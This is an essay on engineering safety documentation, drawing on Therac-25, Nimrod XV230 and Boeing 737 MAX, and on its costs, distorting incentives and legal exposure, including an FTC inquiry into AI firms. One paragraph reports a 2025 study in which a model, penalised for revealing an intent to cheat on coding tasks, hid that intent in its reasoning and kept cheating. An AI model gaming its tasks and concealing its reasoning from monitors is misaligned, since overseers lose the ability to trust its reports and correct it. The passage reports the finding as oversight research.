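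A specification alone might not have revealed the software's faults, one of which appeared only when an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds. A hazard table would have been more likely to help. The earlier model contained the same fault, but its interlocks prevented overdoses. A row for overdoses would have shown that software was now the main safeguard, and a competent reader might well have objected.

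Sharing incident records would almost certainly have helped. After an overdose in Texas in March 1986, AECL told the hospital that it knew of no others, although it had investigated one in Ontario the previous summer. Three weeks later, the Texas machine overdosed a second patient.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 had a safety case. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for about 30 years. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left roughly 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

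Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. The accident is therefore evidence that good documentation can make a system safer. The poor safety case that was actually written may have done harm, because officials who believed experts had examined every hazard had less reason to look for themselves.

Boeing's files contained some of the crucial facts about the 737 MAX before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.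 Boeing didn't share this with the Federal Aviation Administration. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities (2019) found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through disconnected groups, which made its importance hard to recognise.

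Boeing needed a link between the 2.5 degrees, the four-second assumption and the ten-second result, rather than more pages. It also needed a reviewer who could see all three together and refuse approval. Such a reviewer would quite likely have asked for a second sensor or for pilot training. It is less certain that Boeing would have created the link, because it had a strong commercial interest in avoiding extra training.

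The 737 MAX is also the clearest evidence that records help investigators. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records and could work out who had known what, whereas Leveson and Turner had to rely largely on lawsuits and government documents. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

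Three accidents can't show how often documentation works, since investigators study crashes and don't look into flights that landed safely because an engineer had read a hazard table years earlier.

### Ritual compliance

Critics of documentation can point out that the Nimrod team followed a process, held meetings and produced reports. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites similar research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found that the system of governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge", so that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

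Haddon-Cave saw the same danger but did not recommend abolishing safety cases. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having people who know the aircraft write them. The new name matters because someone preparing a risk case starts by looking for what could go wrong, instead of starting with the conclusion that the system is safe and collecting support for it.

Auditors can also check whether documentation has become a ritual by looking for decisions that it changed, as Gomez and colleagues suggest. This doesn't fully answer the critics, because the audit may come after the harm, and a ritual document can be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have checked. A team with no time to think about an entry should therefore leave it blank. The missing result for T31 was more useful to the X-ray company's auditor than a vague sentence about "satisfactory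 testing" would have been.

### Time taken from other safety work

Writing reports takes time that engineers could spend on safety work. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry submission on a draft of the EU Code of Practice, objected to a requirement that companies report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. It argued that this would divert engineers and researchers "towards producing redundant documentation", and that companies should instead report when a model's risks change significantly.

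Companies that would have to do the work have an interest in calling it redundant, and the submission doesn't estimate how many hours it would take. But the complaint is reasonable when nothing has changed and a report is due only because six months have passed. The final Code instead has the yearly assessment mentioned earlier.

The X-ray team's 240 decision entries give a rough idea of how much time an internal record takes. If each of the 30 entries that affect a hazard takes 17 minutes to write, as in the Rome experiment, and each of the other 210 takes two minutes, writing them all takes 15.5 hours. Having an outside engineer spend an hour checking each of the 30 adds 30 hours. The total, 45.5 hours, is roughly 0.6% of the about 8,000 hours a team of five works in a year.

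This estimate leaves out gathering evidence, keeping links up to date and answering auditors' questions, which could easily cost several times as much. Jenkins and colleagues note that even without AI, software documentation often becomes obsolete or inconsistent with the system. The main savings come from writing less about low-risk decisions, and from writing each fact once and linking to it instead of rewriting it for every regulator.

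Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners want to automate as much documentation as possible, but that documenting the reasons for a decision is hard to automate. Because people have to update these explanations by hand, the information that matters most for managing risk is also the most likely to go out of date.

### When the record changes what overseers see

An overseer who relies on a record sees the system through categories that someone else chose. Winecoff and Bogen describe forms in which certain answers automatically trigger a review or a safeguard. This is efficient, but it can oversimplify risks and miss any that the form doesn't cover. If the X-ray company's form includes questions about the patients' age and sex but not the type of machine, a manager may approve the system without thinking about portable machines.

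People also learn what consequences their answers have. According to the House committee, the minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Staff decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function. Regulators could then be given documents that each looked accurate but led them to miss the question they most needed to ask.

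Measurement can change behaviour too. The X-ray team checked a safety assumption by timing how quickly the night radiologist opened flagged images. If the hospital then used those times to rank its staff, radiologists would have a reason to open every image immediately and read it later. The recorded times would improve, but patients would wait just as long.

AI models can also respond to this kind of pressure. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a significant rate. Developers who want a model's written reasoning to remain useful as evidence should be very reluctant to reward or penalise the model for what it writes there.

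Overseers can reduce these problems by sometimes checking the system itself as well as the record, as the X-ray company's auditor did when she read the live settings. Forms should also have a space for risks that don't fit any category, and people who fill it in should not be punished with extra work.

### Leaks of dangerous or commercial detail

The industry submission warned that parts of the draft Code would expose trade secrets. Its examples included descriptions of how a model's architecture departs from standard practice and of "each step or stage" of training. It also raised concerns about information hazards, meaning details that could help someone cause harm.

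These objections concern what a company must give to outsiders. They don't justify leaving something out of an internal record, which the company can protect with restricted files of the kind described earlier. But a written record can still be stolen. A good hazard table lists a model's weak points in order of severity, so a thief who takes it doesn't have to search ten thousand emails to find them.

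Detailed logs also threaten privacy. Jenkins and colleagues warn that people with access to an AI agent's logs could use them for surveillance. Deciding how much to log requires weighing accountability against privacy, so better security can't settle it. The conflict is mild for most design decisions. For example, a record of the reasons for a cut-off of 0.3 would contain no patient's name and be of little use to an attacker.

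### Written doubts in court

Tom Hale, the radiologist on the X-ray team, wrote "I would not release this yet" shortly before the company released the software. If the software then missed a collapsed lung and the patient sued, the patient's lawyer would probably read that sentence to the court. Colleagues who watched this happen might raise their next doubt in conversation rather than in writing.

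This fear is reasonable. In the criminal case over the 737 MAX, prosecutors relied on internal messages between two Boeing pilots, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve the charge against it. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots. Winecoff and Bogen consider it plausible that legal and public-relations risks discourage people from writing down ethical concerns about AI, but they cite no measurement of this effect.

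Kierans and colleagues take the opposite view, that thorough documentation lowers liability for responsible developers. A US court deciding whether a company was negligent may consider what was reasonable as well as what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A developer might therefore want a record showing that it weighed the cost of a safeguard against the harm it could prevent. The X-ray team's entry on why it rejected a cut-off of 0.2 is such a record.

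Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, attorneys and insurers. They found that comprehensive governance documentation can significantly reduce liability and make insurance and financing easier to get. This is useful evidence about how such professionals think, but it comes from another industry and doesn't measure how lawsuits turned out. Kierans and colleagues argue that strict documentation rules have helped innovation in aviation software by reducing uncertainty about liability. But the 737 MAX went through that industry's certification process, so the rules don't guarantee that the important facts reach the regulator.

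Both sides can be right about different companies. A developer that recorded a serious danger and ignored it will deservedly look worse than if it had kept no record. A careful developer can use its record to show that it took the danger seriously, but a court will read the entry knowing how things turned out. Hale's sentence is most damaging on its own, and much less so alongside Clara Weiss's reply, which limited the release to the day shift.

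An inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, may soon test these arguments on AI companies. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible violations, as an FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies.

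Internal documents that contradict a company's marketing matter because the FTC can act against deceptive practices. Suppose a company advertised its model as safe for children while its engineers were writing that the age filter often failed. The engineers' notes would be evidence of deception. The company could avoid the problem by correcting the advertisement or repairing the filter. If it told the engineers to stop writing notes, children would be no safer and the advertisement would still be false.

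Investigators can ask about doubts that a company never wrote down. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and that its spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. An executive who has to explain a release decision under oath is better off with a dated record than with a two-year-old memory. The inquiry could still make companies more cautious about what they write. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

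The law could do more to reward candour. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability for radiological damage, and suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety and documentation standards. Developers would then have less to fear from keeping honest records, but, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge of the nuclear cap, a cap does not limit the harm itself. Victims of a very large accident might recover only part of their losses. A narrower rule could protect a written objection from use in court if the company had answered it and shown it to an independent auditor, while leaving liability for the harm unchanged.
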